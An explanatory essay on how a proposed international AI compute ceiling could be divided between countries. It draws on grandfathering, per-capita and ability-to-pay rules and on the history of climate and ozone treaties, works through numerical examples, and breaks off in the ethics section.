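# Grandfathering and climate equity principles as rules for dividing compute between countries

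## What a compute ceiling would divide, and the rules for dividing it

Grandfathering means giving each party to an agreement a share in proportion to what it already has. Since the early 1990s, governments have argued over whether to divide limits on greenhouse gas emissions this way, or by population, wealth, or responsibility for the problem. They would face the same argument if they agreed on a compute ceiling, an upper limit on the computing power they may together hold or use for artificial intelligence (AI). Such agreements exist only as proposals. Their advocates point out that more computing power has so far meant more capable AI systems, and fear that some future systems will be too dangerous to build.

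### Compute and how to count it

In AI policy, compute (short for computing power) means both the processing capacity of specialised AI chips and the amount of calculation that people do with them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic) for the total in a job, and FLOPS for the number of steps per second that a chip or cluster of chips can perform. A data centre that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second needs a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to complete 10²⁴ operations, while a centre with a tenth of that capacity needs about 116 days.

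Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, which AI also needs. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a buyer, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or a program. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, and their power consumption is hard to hide. The capacities of different chips can be measured and added together. Very few firms can make these chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines for the most advanced ones, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory.

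Chips differ widely in speed, so a count needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, converts each type of chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* defines a country's total compute as its stock of processors weighted by the effectiveness of each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026.

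Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on chips' paper specifications, and real performance can differ. This would matter more in a treaty than in a database, because a country whose chips fell short of their specifications would get less useful capacity than its allowance permitted.

The existing counts are also estimates. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments by dividing its revenue by likely prices. This gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025, whereas Nvidia's chief executive had spoken of 3 million. Nvidia discloses more than its competitors do. Ownership is even harder to establish. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Governments would add declarations and inspections, but any error left in a country's count would also affect its share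 if shares were based on existing holdings.

### Three kinds of limit

Several recent proposals limit the size of a single training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit any run above a fixed number of operations (10²⁴ in their draft), and *The Closing Window* (2026) adopts the same design. This kind of limit leaves nothing to divide between countries, because the same number applies to every developer and training a model in one country does not reduce what another country may train. Governments would loosen the limit by raising that number, as Finke (2026) assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

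A limit of this kind restricts a country more if its developers already train above the threshold. It does not cap national totals, so a country with ten times as many chips could train ten times as many models just below the threshold, or serve ten times as many users. Finke expects AI to keep improving under the limit through better data and algorithms. Checking compliance would require measuring calculations as well as chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering among the techniques that do not yet exist at the standard governance would require.

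If a treaty limits its parties to a combined stock of a million H100-equivalents, a larger share for one country leaves less for the others, so somebody has to set national shares. Treaty drafters have mostly avoided setting such shares. None of the kinds of measure that Koopmanschap and Barten extract from their eight proposals caps a country's total. Hmaidi and Chang's *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress* describes a closer precedent, the American plan for worldwide export quotas on AI chips. Under that plan, however, one government set limits for others, and no group of states divided a common total.

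A stock limit would also need a rule for deciding which country each chip counts toward. A company from one country may own a data centre in a second and rent it to customers in a third. Emissions accounting has a similar problem, since statisticians can assign the emissions from making a product to the country where the factory is, the country where the company is resident, or the country that consumes the product.

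The remaining option is to limit the production of new chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss a yearly cap, which they call a crude "compute quota". They expect it to raise prices, hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute, and discourage investment in factories. A cap alone would not let governments choose who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out. Two of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include production caps. Al Ramiah and colleagues outline a version in which chip-producing countries or blocs, such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would give quotas to their own manufacturers.

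That arrangement divides the right to make chips, which most countries could not use. A country without an advanced chip factory cares about the right to buy them. So a production limit raises the questions of how to divide the right to make chips and how to divide the right to buy them, and rules based on population or wealth make sense mainly for the right to buy.

A country's share of chip purchases becomes its share of the chip stock fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip lasts roughly three to six years. If governments left existing chips alone and divided only the new ones, each country's share of the working stock would move towards its share of new chips as the old ones wore out. Choosing an allocation rule is therefore much the same problem whether the limit applies to stocks or to purchases, except that a limit on purchases would take a few years longer to change each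 country's share of the stock.

### One formula, several indicators

Once there is a total to divide, the simple rules all have the same form. Write C for the ceiling, xᵢ for some indicator of country i, and sᵢ for its share. With n parties,

sᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

and country i may hold sᵢ × C. Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister (2021), in *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water*, a study for the Swiss environment office, use this form for several rules. What changes from rule to rule is the indicator.

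Under grandfathering, xᵢ is what the country held in a chosen baseline year. Muller (2001), in *Fair Compromise in a Morally Complex World*, points out that this amounts to the same percentage change for everyone. If the ceiling is 10 per cent below the parties' combined baseline, each country's allowance is 10 per cent below its own baseline. The choice of year matters for compute because the stock has grown so fast. According to Epoch AI, the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock, so a baseline two years old would be based on a small part of the chips now running.

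Equal per-capita allocation uses population as the indicator. GDP-based allocation uses the size of the economy, which is commonly measured in two ways. GDP at market rates converts each country's output into dollars at the going exchange rate, which makes it the closer measure of what a country could spend on imported chips. GDP at purchasing power adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in some countries than in others, so it is closer to the volume of goods and services a country produces. This adjustment usually raises the figure for poorer countries, where rents and services are cheap. Equal national shares set xᵢ to 1 for every state, so that each gets 1/n. The 1991 START treaty similarly set the same nuclear arms ceilings for the United States and the Soviet Union.

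Suppose two countries, A and B, agree on a joint ceiling of one million H100-equivalents, which is the total they hold now. A is richer and has most of the chips, but B has four times as many people.

| Rule | Indicator for A | Indicator for B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering (current holdings) | 800,000 | 200,000 | 80% | 20% |
| GDP at market rates | $6 trillion | $4 trillion | 60% | 40% |
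| Equal national shares | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| GDP at purchasing power | $6 trillion | $9 trillion | 40% | 60% |
| Equal per-capita | 100 million people | 400 million people | 20% | 80% |

If A had held 180,000 H100-equivalents two years earlier and B 20,000, grandfathering from that baseline would give A 90 per cent instead of 80. Equal per-capita allocation would require A to give up or switch off 600,000 of its 800,000. B would receive an allowance of 800,000 while owning 200,000, leaving it a surplus entitlement of 600,000 that it could fill with new chips or perhaps sell.

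The same rule can force countries to give up chips under a low ceiling and take none from anyone under a high one. A country must give up chips when its share of the ceiling, sᵢ × C, is smaller than its present holdings. At a ceiling of four million H100-equivalents, A's 20 per cent comes to 800,000, so it keeps everything it has and the only dispute is over who may grow.

### Blends and moving weights

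If each country backs the rule that favours it most, A claims 80 per cent and so does B. Muller found a milder form of this in a model of world emissions based on 1995 data, where the regions that gained from grandfathering would have claimed 66 per cent of the total under it, and those that gained from per-capita shares 69 per cent under theirs. One way out is to average the two. With gᵢ for the grandfathered share, pᵢ for the per-capita share and a weight w between 0 and 1,

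sᵢ = w × gᵢ + (1 − w) × pᵢ

and the argument moves to the value of w. Muller's own answer was a vote. Each party ranks the rules, and its ranking counts in proportion to its population. For A and B this puts a weight of 0.8 on per-capita shares and 0.2 on grandfathering, which leaves A with 32 per cent. A would presumably object that counting votes by population settles most of the question in advance.

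Contraction and convergence, which the Global Commons Institute devised for emissions in the early 1990s, lowers the weight over time. The weight w starts at 1, which gives grandfathered shares, and reaches 0 by an agreed date, when shares are equal per head. If w falls in a straight line over ten years, A's share drops by six percentage points a year, from 80 per cent to 50 per cent in year five and 20 per cent in year ten. Under a constant ceiling of one million H100-equivalents, A's allowance falls by 60,000 a year. A might manage the early years without scrapping working chips. If chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, A retires 160,000 in the first year anyway and can meet its lower allowance by buying only 100,000 replacements.

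The "contraction" in the name refers to the shrinking total of emissions, but a compute ceiling might well rise. If it climbed steadily from one million to four million over the same ten years, A's allowance would rise from 800,000 to 1.25 million at the halfway point, then fall back to 800,000 by the end.

### Why common but differentiated responsibilities is not a formula

Negotiators would probably also bring to compute the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), from the 1992 United Nations climate convention. Under CBDR, all states share a duty to act, but how much each owes depends on its responsibility for the problem and its capability to deal with it. The principle does not specify which indicators measure responsibility and capability, from what year responsibility runs, or how to weigh the two against each other. Kulionis and colleagues left historical responsibility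 out of their calculations, mainly because of gaps in the data and complications such as the choice of a start year.

They did write a formula for capability, and it shows how much CBDR leaves undecided. Their "ability to pay" rule multiplies a country's number of workers by output per worker raised to the power −0.5, so richer countries receive less. With population in place of workers and GDP at market rates, A's share is about 9 per cent. That share depends on the choice of exponent. At 0 the rule is the same as equal per-capita allocation and A gets 20 per cent, while at −1 it gets 4 per cent.

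Capability can also be read as a duty to cut back from what a country would otherwise have had. Suppose A and B both plan to expand by half, to 1.2 million and 300,000 H100-equivalents respectively, and the ceiling stays at one million. Together they must forgo 500,000. If they split this reduction in proportion to GDP at market rates, A forgoes 300,000 and B 200,000. The richer country makes the larger cut, as the principle seems to require, but ends up with 90 per cent of the compute, more than it would have had under grandfathering.

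## The treaty record: how emissions limits were divided from Kyoto to Paris

Governments have never agreed on a rule for dividing the world's greenhouse gas emissions between countries. In 1992 they agreed on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). In 1997 they agreed on a list of targets for industrialised countries, and in 2015 on a procedure for each country to set its own target. By contrast, nearly every country accepted limits calculated by formula under the treaties on ozone-depleting chemicals.

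### The 1992 convention and the Berlin Mandate

Most of the later arguments have a basis in the preamble to the United Nations (1992) Framework Convention on Climate Change. In it, governments noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, that emissions per head in developing countries were still relatively low, and that developing countries' share of the total would grow. Article 3.1 names equity as the basis for protecting the climate. It expects each party to do what its "common but differentiated responsibilities" and its capabilities require, and developed countries to take the lead. Under Article 4.7, how much developing countries do depends on the money and technology that developed countries provide.

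Governments have disagreed about what this means ever since. Developing countries have tied CBDR to historical responsibility and developed countries to capability, according to *For Climate-and-Trade Policies, the Principle of “Common but Differentiated Responsibilities” Cuts Both Ways*, an issue brief from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future. The choice matters most for countries that industrialised late and fast, because their capability grows much sooner than their share of past emissions.

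In practice the drafters assigned duties by listing countries. Annex I named the industrialised countries, including Russia and other former communist states in Europe, and these agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. All other countries, including China, took on general duties without numerical targets. Fabre (2025), in *From Global Policies to Phase Out Fossil Fuels To a Sustainable Union*, points out that the 1992 categories are badly outdated: Singapore, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Slovenia are all richer than Greece, but only Greece has the financial obligations of a developed country. Newly rich countries resist reclassification, and the older rich countries are reluctant to pay more until the newly rich ones pay too.

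The parties' first conference, held in Berlin in 1995, made the division sharper. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), a history of the negotiations written for the Convention's secretariat, describes the resulting Berlin Mandate. Governments judged the existing commitments inadequate and opened talks on numerical targets for Annex I countries, with no new commitments for other countries. They had therefore decided which countries would have limits before they discussed how to divide the allowed emissions among them.

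### How Kyoto's targets came about

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, each industrialised country received an allowance for the five years from 2008 to 2012, its "assigned amount":

aᵢ = 5 × qᵢ × eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the country's emissions in 1990 and qᵢ is the percentage it accepted. The American figure was 93 per cent, which would have allowed the United States 4.65 times its 1990 emissions over the five years. If every country had accepted the same percentage, the rule would have been pure grandfathering. The actual percentages ran from 92 to 110, so the allowances of two countries with equal emissions in 1990 could differ by at most about a fifth. UNFCCC's *Targets for the first commitment period* lists 31 of the 38 countries with targets between 6 and 8 per cent below their baselines. A per-capita rule would have spread the targets much further apart, since Americans emitted roughly twice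 as much per head as Europeans.

The table follows five parties from their opening proposals to their final targets, using the figures that Depledge gives. All are changes from 1990.

| Party | Opening proposal | Chair's list, 9 December 1997 | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0% | −5% | −7% |
| European Union | −15% | −8% | −8% |
| Japan | −5% as a general rate, differentiated between parties | −4.5% | −6% |
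| Russia | 0% | −5% | 0% |
| Australia | No formal figure | +5% | +8% |

Several countries had proposed formulas for setting these differences, but none was used. Australia, a large coal exporter, proposed weaker targets for countries with fossil-fuel-intensive exports and growing populations. Iceland and Norway, which get most of their electricity from hydropower and geothermal energy, wanted more lenient targets for countries with a high share of renewable energy. Switzerland wanted targets to vary with emissions per person. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, kept all the suggested criteria in a draft annex until the last week, then deleted the annex when it was clear that countries would not agree on them.

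Estrada gave the parties until three in the afternoon on 9 December to hand in numbers. None officially did, so he wrote his own list from earlier pledges and from what he had heard of negotiators' limits. The EU's 8 per cent was roughly halfway between its own proposal of 15 and the American proposal of zero. On the last night delegates walked to the podium with their final figures, and the secretariat copied them into a blank annex. All but nine parties kept Estrada's number. Depledge describes the outcome as a de facto form of pledging, in which each party took the target it could agree to.

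Muller instead interprets the same numbers as a consensus among industrialised countries on roughly equal percentage cuts. Both descriptions can be right. The EU had asked for "equivalence of effort", meaning it would do no more than the other major players, and Estrada promised comparable rates for the big economies. An equal percentage is the easiest standard of comparability to check, and governments could move towards it without accepting it as a principle of fairness. Muller adds that there was no such consensus on a worldwide distribution.

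The EU divided its own total between richer and poorer members. Its March 1997 plan would have required Luxembourg to cut emissions by 30 per cent and allowed Portugal to increase them by 40 per cent. EU negotiators then opposed differentiated targets for other countries, citing how hard it had been to reach this deal even among fifteen states already in a political union. Australia replied by proposing targets that ranged from −30 to +40 per cent.

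The baseline year caused less trouble than the percentages. Canada, Iceland and Norway wanted the option of averaging several years, but data from before 1990 were too patchy. Japan later proposed 1995, and Estrada resisted because 1990 was one of the few points most parties already accepted. The parties made an exception for three industrial gases whose emissions had risen in many countries since 1990. The United States proposed a 1995 baseline for these gases, mainly to help Japan. Norway objected that it had already cut its own emissions of them and would lose by the change. The parties agreed to let each country choose either year. Letting countries choose appeals to negotiators because no country loses, but it raises the total emissions allowed.

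### Surplus entitlements

The economies of former communist countries shrank after 1990, and so did their emissions, by about a third in Russia and more than half in Ukraine. Suppose a country emitted 100 units in 1990 and emits 65 a year from 2008 to 2012. A target of 100 per cent of its 1990 level allows it 500 units over those five years. It uses 325 and can sell the other 175. The buyer may then emit 175 units more than its own target allows, although the seller took no action to cut its emissions. Negotiators called this surplus "hot air".

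Negotiators knew about the problem before they signed the Kyoto Protocol. Depledge dates the first complaint to the summer of 1997, when the EU warned that rich countries would meet their targets by buying reductions that had already happened. Estrada's draft that October would have banned trading based on these earlier reductions. He dropped the ban at Kyoto, and on the last night Russia and Ukraine moved from the 5 per cent cut on his list to no cut.

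Part of the explanation may be that the treaty could take effect only once Annex I countries with 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States and either the EU or Russia could together block it. After President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004. Russia would have had less reason to ratify if it had had no emissions allowances to sell.

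By the end of the first period, unused allowances came to about 13 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly half of them Russian. When governments agreed a second set of Kyoto targets at Doha in 2012, they added a clause cancelling any allowance above a country's average emissions in 2008 to 2010. The clause left Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan no room to increase their emissions, and all three protested. Russia had already declined a second target.

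Under a fixed ceiling, growing more slowly than other countries since the baseline year can produce a surplus, just as a shrinking economy can. In the earlier example of countries A and B, A held 90 per cent of the chips two years ago and holds 80 per cent now. With a ceiling of one million H100-equivalents and the older baseline, A's allowance is 900,000 and its stock is 800,000, which leaves it a surplus of 100,000.

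### The rules that lost

In May 1997 Brazil proposed that industrialised countries together cut emissions by 30 per cent by 2020 and divide the cuts according to how much each had contributed to the build-up of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. This formula, based on historical responsibility, would have required the deepest cuts from early industrialisers such as Britain, because much of the gas they emitted long ago is still in the air. A country that exceeded its limit would have paid into a clean development fund for projects in developing countries.

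The Kyoto conference did not adopt the allocation formula. One practical obstacle was that the formula required estimates for more than a century, and negotiators had found the data too incomplete even to average 1988 to 1992. The conference passed the formula to its scientific advisers, and modellers worked on it for another decade without a political decision. By the end of the conference, the parties had turned the fund from a penalty for non-compliance into the Clean Development Mechanism, under which rich countries could pay for cuts in poor ones and count them towards their own targets.

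Proposals based on emissions per head fared little better. France wanted average emissions per head in industrialised countries to fall by 7 to 10 per cent, and France and Spain together suggested gradually narrowing the gap between countries. France dropped its formula once the EU had a common target. India and a group of African states proposed contraction and convergence in the closing hours at Kyoto, but developing countries were not ready to accept a cap and rich countries would not yet accept equal shares per head. In 2000 a British royal commission recommended contraction and convergence along with a 60 per cent cut in national emissions by 2050, and the government adopted the target without the sharing rule.

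Around 2009 researchers at Chinese state institutions, among them the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the State Council's Development Research Center, put forward a combination of population and history. Each country would get an equal amount per head over a long period that includes the past. If B is the total that the world may emit between a start year and an end year, pᵢ is the country's share of world population and hᵢ is what it has emitted since the start year, then what it has left is

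rᵢ = pᵢ × B − hᵢ

If two countries with equal populations share a total of 1,000 units, each is entitled to 500. If the first has already emitted 450 and the second 100, they have 50 and 400 left. If the first has already emitted 600, it is 100 over its share and must buy units from the second before it can emit any more. A later start year leaves out some of the first country's past emissions and greatly improves its position, so each country's share under these proposals depends on the start year as well as the principle.

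Experts from Brazil, South Africa, India and China published a joint report on such budgets in 2011, in which the four national teams set out different versions. No climate treaty contains one, partly because of the money involved. Fabre estimates that equal per-capita rights to the remaining carbon budget alone would move about 0.3 per cent of world GDP a year from high to low emitters between 2030 and 2080. Counting past emissions would add to that, and he cites an estimate that the global North owes the South $26 trillion.

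### The American and Chinese positions, 1997 to 2011

Five months before Kyoto, the U.S. Senate passed *S. Res. 98* (1997), the Byrd-Hagel resolution, by 95 votes to 0 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). It stated that the United States should not sign an agreement that limited Annex I emissions unless developing countries took on "new specific scheduled commitments" within the same compliance period. It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. Senators noted that developing countries' emissions could pass those of the industrialised world as early as 2015, and they expected unequal treatment to hurt American employment and trade.

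The senators' conditions were looser than the vote suggests. Developing countries could meet them by committing to "limit" emissions, even without cuts. On paper, a treaty that let Chinese emissions grow along an agreed path could have qualified. But there was little agreement about how to apply the conditions. When President Clinton presented his plan that October, one senator argued in the Congressional Record that it fell short on developing countries, and complained that some of his colleagues thought it complied.

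American negotiators had already proposed that by 2005 the parties adopt binding provisions giving every country a quantitative emissions obligation. Estrada kept this proposal out of the negotiations because it lay outside the Berlin Mandate. At Kyoto, New Zealand proposed a milder version, in which a review would end in binding commitments for all but the least developed countries. It drew 46 speeches, most of them hostile.

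China negotiated as part of the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, which refused any new commitments. The bloc also opposed an article that would have let a developing country volunteer for a target. Talk of extending limits to all countries had made a voluntary clause look like a first step towards compulsory targets. In the final session, fourteen speakers opposed the article and thirteen supported it, and Estrada deleted it for lack of consensus. When Argentina tried to revive the idea, China and Saudi Arabia objected.

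The bloc also opposed any term implying that industrialised countries had a right to emit, so the "emission budget" in American drafts became an "assigned amount". It opposed emissions trading partly on the ground that it would create emission rights. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty* reports that developing countries were arguing at the time that they emitted far less than developed nations, both in total and per head. They used the per-capita comparison to explain why they should have no limit, and mostly did not ask for a share based on it.

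Clinton's government signed the Protocol in 1998 and never sent it to the Senate. Bush rejected it in 2001 because it exempted countries such as China and India and because of its cost to the American economy, the same two objections as in the Byrd-Hagel resolution. China ratified it without an emissions target and overtook the United States as the largest annual emitter a few years later.

At Copenhagen in 2009, China resisted a goal of halving world emissions by 2050, even though the accompanying 80 per cent cut would have applied only to industrialised countries. It resisted because the two targets together implied a limit on developing countries' emissions. If industrialised and developing countries each emit 50 units, halving the total leaves 50, and an 80 per cent cut leaves industrialised countries with 10 of those. Developing countries would have the other 40, a cut of a fifth, while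 their populations were still growing.

Governments clashed over equity at Durban in December 2011. They agreed to negotiate, by 2015, an agreement "applicable to all Parties", and their decision mentions neither equity nor CBDR. Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, reportedly told his counterparts that the United States was out if equity went into the text. In these talks, "equity" had come to mean the 1992 division of countries into two groups, which Washington wanted to end. China and India accepted the text and then argued that equity still applied, because the new agreement would fall under the Convention and therefore its principles.

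### Why Paris replaced shares with pledges

By then the Kyoto method was failing because too few countries had targets. All 36 countries that took full part in the first period complied, though nine did so only by paying for reductions elsewhere, according to Surf Wiki, a mirror of Wikipedia. But world emissions rose by 32 per cent between 1990 and 2010, mostly in countries without targets. Canada, whose emissions were far above its allowance, gave notice of withdrawal days after the Durban conference.

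Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, a "nationally determined contribution", and updates it every five years. Fabre attributes the self-set targets to the lack of consensus on burden-sharing: CBDR did not settle how to weigh equal shares per head against history or ability to pay, so countries could not agree on binding national numbers. American law was another reason, because a treaty with new binding targets would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, while President Obama could join an agreement with self-set targets on his own authority. On the last day, American negotiators found a "shall" in the sentence on developed countries' targets and held up the conference until it became "should".

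The United States and China prepared the way for the Paris Agreement with a joint announcement in November 2014. President Obama offered to cut US emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025, and President Xi Jinping said that Chinese emissions would peak around 2030. Their targets differed in kind and date, and neither president said what share of world emissions either country should have. They also qualified the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) with the phrase "in light of different national circumstances", which was later included in the Paris text. Resources for the Future says the phrase was meant to encourage developing countries to do more if they had the capacity.

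Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, which asks what AI regulation could borrow from climate treaties, contrasts Paris with Kyoto's collectively negotiated targets. It suggests that those strict targets kept countries such as the United States out. The contrast is smaller in Depledge's account, because Kyoto's parties also largely chose their own targets. However, they chose them in the same room, under pressure from a chair who was aiming for a total, and the targets then became binding.

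The Paris Agreement dropped any guarantee that national targets would fit a global total. Countries do not have to use a common indicator, and they face no penalty for missing their targets. Fabre cites estimates that world emissions would be 51 billion tonnes in 2030 if every country met its pledge, whereas a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C requires 41 billion.

Self-set pledges can also create surpluses, because a government can set its limit above what it would emit anyway. Kyoto's hot air came instead from an economic collapse after the baseline year. In Fabre's example, two regions would each emit 750 units if they did nothing. One pledges 500 and the other pledges 1,000, which requires no cuts. Without trading, emissions total 1,250. If the second region sells 250 units of its unused pledge to the first, the first can keep emitting 750 and still claim to have met its pledge,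 and the total rises to 1,500.

### The law and the parties in 2026

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. The judges held unanimously that countries do not have complete freedom in setting their pledges, which must reflect their highest possible ambition. They described CBDR as a way of distributing burdens equitably that takes account of past and current emissions, capabilities and national circumstances, and added that a country's status as developed or developing can change. They gave no weights or formula for dividing the burden. The opinion does not bind governments, but litigants can use it to attack a pledge as too weak. The judges also found that customary international law, which applies to states outside the climate treaties too, requires states to prevent environmental harm and to cooperate.

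The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that its exit from the Framework Convention is due in 2027. Leaving the Convention goes further than the earlier refusals, since Bush rejected Kyoto but stayed in the Convention. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, report that in November the government sent no delegation to the annual conference for the second year running. According to Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, it has also abandoned the emissions pledge that the Biden administration made in 2024. An objection to how the burden is shared cannot explain these decisions, because Paris assigned no shares and President Trump, who calls global warming a "con job", rejects the case for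 limits of any size.

China has stayed in the Paris Agreement and keeps its status as a developing country. In September 2025 Xi Jinping announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions, to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. Like the Kyoto targets, this is a percentage cut from the country's own emissions, but the baseline is the highest level they ever reach.

### Formulas that states did accept: Montreal and Kigali

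The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Industrialised countries agreed to cut their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by equal percentages from their own 1986 levels, at first to half and later to zero by 1996. This was grandfathering, because countries that already used more CFCs were allowed to use more until the phase-out.

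Developing countries qualified for separate treatment through a per-capita test. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person per year could delay each step by ten years. Americans used roughly a kilogram per head at the time, while China and India were far below the threshold. When the limits reached these countries, the baseline for each was the lower of two figures:

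bᵢ = min (average consumption in 1995–97, 0.3 kg × population)

A poor country could raise its baseline by using more CFCs before 1997, but only up to a fixed amount per person. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after the richer parties had set up a fund to pay for poorer countries to switch to other chemicals.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extends the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the older chemicals and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. It has no per-capita cap. It differentiates by baseline and date:

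| Group | HFC baseline years | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 2011–13 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut by 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | 2020–22 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states | 2024–26 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut by 2047 |

Each baseline also includes an addition for the older chemicals that HFCs were replacing. The addition is 15 per cent of a country's baseline for those chemicals in most industrialised countries and 65 per cent in developing ones. The developing countries thus accepted grandfathering on condition that the baseline years came after they had grown. That condition created a bad incentive, because every extra tonne consumed in the baseline years would enlarge the later allowance, and when negotiators fixed the terms in 2016, those years were still four years away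 for China and eight for India.

The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, including its ten-year delay for developing countries, by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. It approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 to 27 in 2022, although the amendment gave China nine years longer than the United States to reach its final limit. In 2022 senators also declared, without a dissenting vote, that China is not a developing country, and instructed the State Department to seek its reclassification. So the Senate's position in 1997 did not come from a fixed rule against unequal schedules. The costs differed because American chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for CFCs and HFCs, while nobody had a comparable substitute for coal and oil.

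### Why acceptance is hard to credit to a rule

The Montreal Protocol combined its formulas with funding for poorer parties and restrictions on trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Governments may have signed to get the funding or keep access to supplies, with little thought about whether the baseline was fair. No comparable treaty used the same formula without either inducement, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much the formula itself mattered. The CFC limits also fell to zero, so a larger share gave a country only a few extra years of use and was easier for others to concede. Under a lasting compute ceiling, a larger share would keep its value. This is closer to the Kigali Amendment, where the final allowances are a fixed percentage of each country's baseline.

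Refusals are just as hard to interpret. The United States rejected Kyoto although the treaty allowed it 93 per cent of a very high baseline, and its stated objections were to cost and to China's exemption. China refused any numerical limit in 1997, so its votes that year do not show which formula it would have preferred if it had been forced to accept one. No negotiation ever offered governments a choice among grandfathered, per-capita and cumulative shares of a worldwide total. The firmest finding is therefore narrow. Large emitters and large users accepted limits calculated from their own past levels, while countries that were still growing accepted such limits only with later baselines, as in the ozone treaties, or with a baseline at their own peak, as in China's latest pledge.

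These governments also did not think they were dividing a source of military strength. The United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed on START's equal ceilings, a rule that no climate treaty has used for national allowances.

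## Ethical arguments for each rule, and whether they carry over to compute

Governments have usually based emissions limits on past emissions, a practice called grandfathering that philosophers have usually thought unjust. In 2009 the political theorist Simon Caney wrote that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended it. *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens 2011) quotes his remark and then defends the practice, and *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (Knight 2013) offers a different defence. The rival rules had defenders much earlier. All these arguments are about greenhouse gases, though, and some of their premises are true of gases but not of chips.

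### Five differences between emissions and compute

Nobody made or bought the atmosphere, but companies and governments bought their chips, so a country that had to reduce its stock would be telling owners to switch off something they had paid for. A ceiling on total compute also creates allowances, which nobody has bought. If governments set the ceiling at the point where more compute would be too dangerous, each allowance is a share of the risk that the world is willing to run. Several of the arguments below lead to different conclusions depending on whether a treaty divides the chips or the allowances.

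Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, whatever its source, so a country's emissions are a fairly good measure of the harm it has done. Its chip count is a poor measure, because a chip does no comparable damage just by running, and the same processor can forecast the weather or help to plan a cyberattack.

Much of the carbon dioxide that countries emit stays in the air for centuries. The Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) describes a single cumulative budget, in which whatever one person emits becomes unavailable to everyone else. Caney's *Just Emissions* (2012) cites an estimate that humanity could emit just under a trillion tonnes of carbon between 1750 and 2500 and keep an even chance of holding warming to 2 °C, but about half of that had already been emitted. Chips wear out much sooner, so if country A holds 800,000 of a permitted million today,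 nearly the whole million can be divided again in a few years. A would still keep what it had produced in the meantime, such as trained models, revenue and experience.

Compute can also give a country power over its rivals through weapons design, intelligence work and cyber operations. A government might therefore prefer 500,000 chips out of a million to 700,000 out of 2.1 million, because it would have half the total instead of a third. With emissions, it would normally take the larger allowance even if its share were smaller, unless it worried about trade competition.

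Finally, an unused compute allowance is harder to use than an unused emissions allowance, because a country can use the latter by burning coal but needs chips to use the former, and very few firms can make them. A government could sign a treaty that entitles B to 800,000 chips and still forbid its own companies to sell B any.

### Grandfathering as a property claim

Bovens starts from John Locke's account of how common land becomes private. People may fence off and farm unused land if they leave enough equally good land for others, so that nobody ends up worse off, and if they take no more than they can use. Fencing stops once more of it would break the first condition. By then some people have large plots and others have small ones or none, but the procedure was fair.

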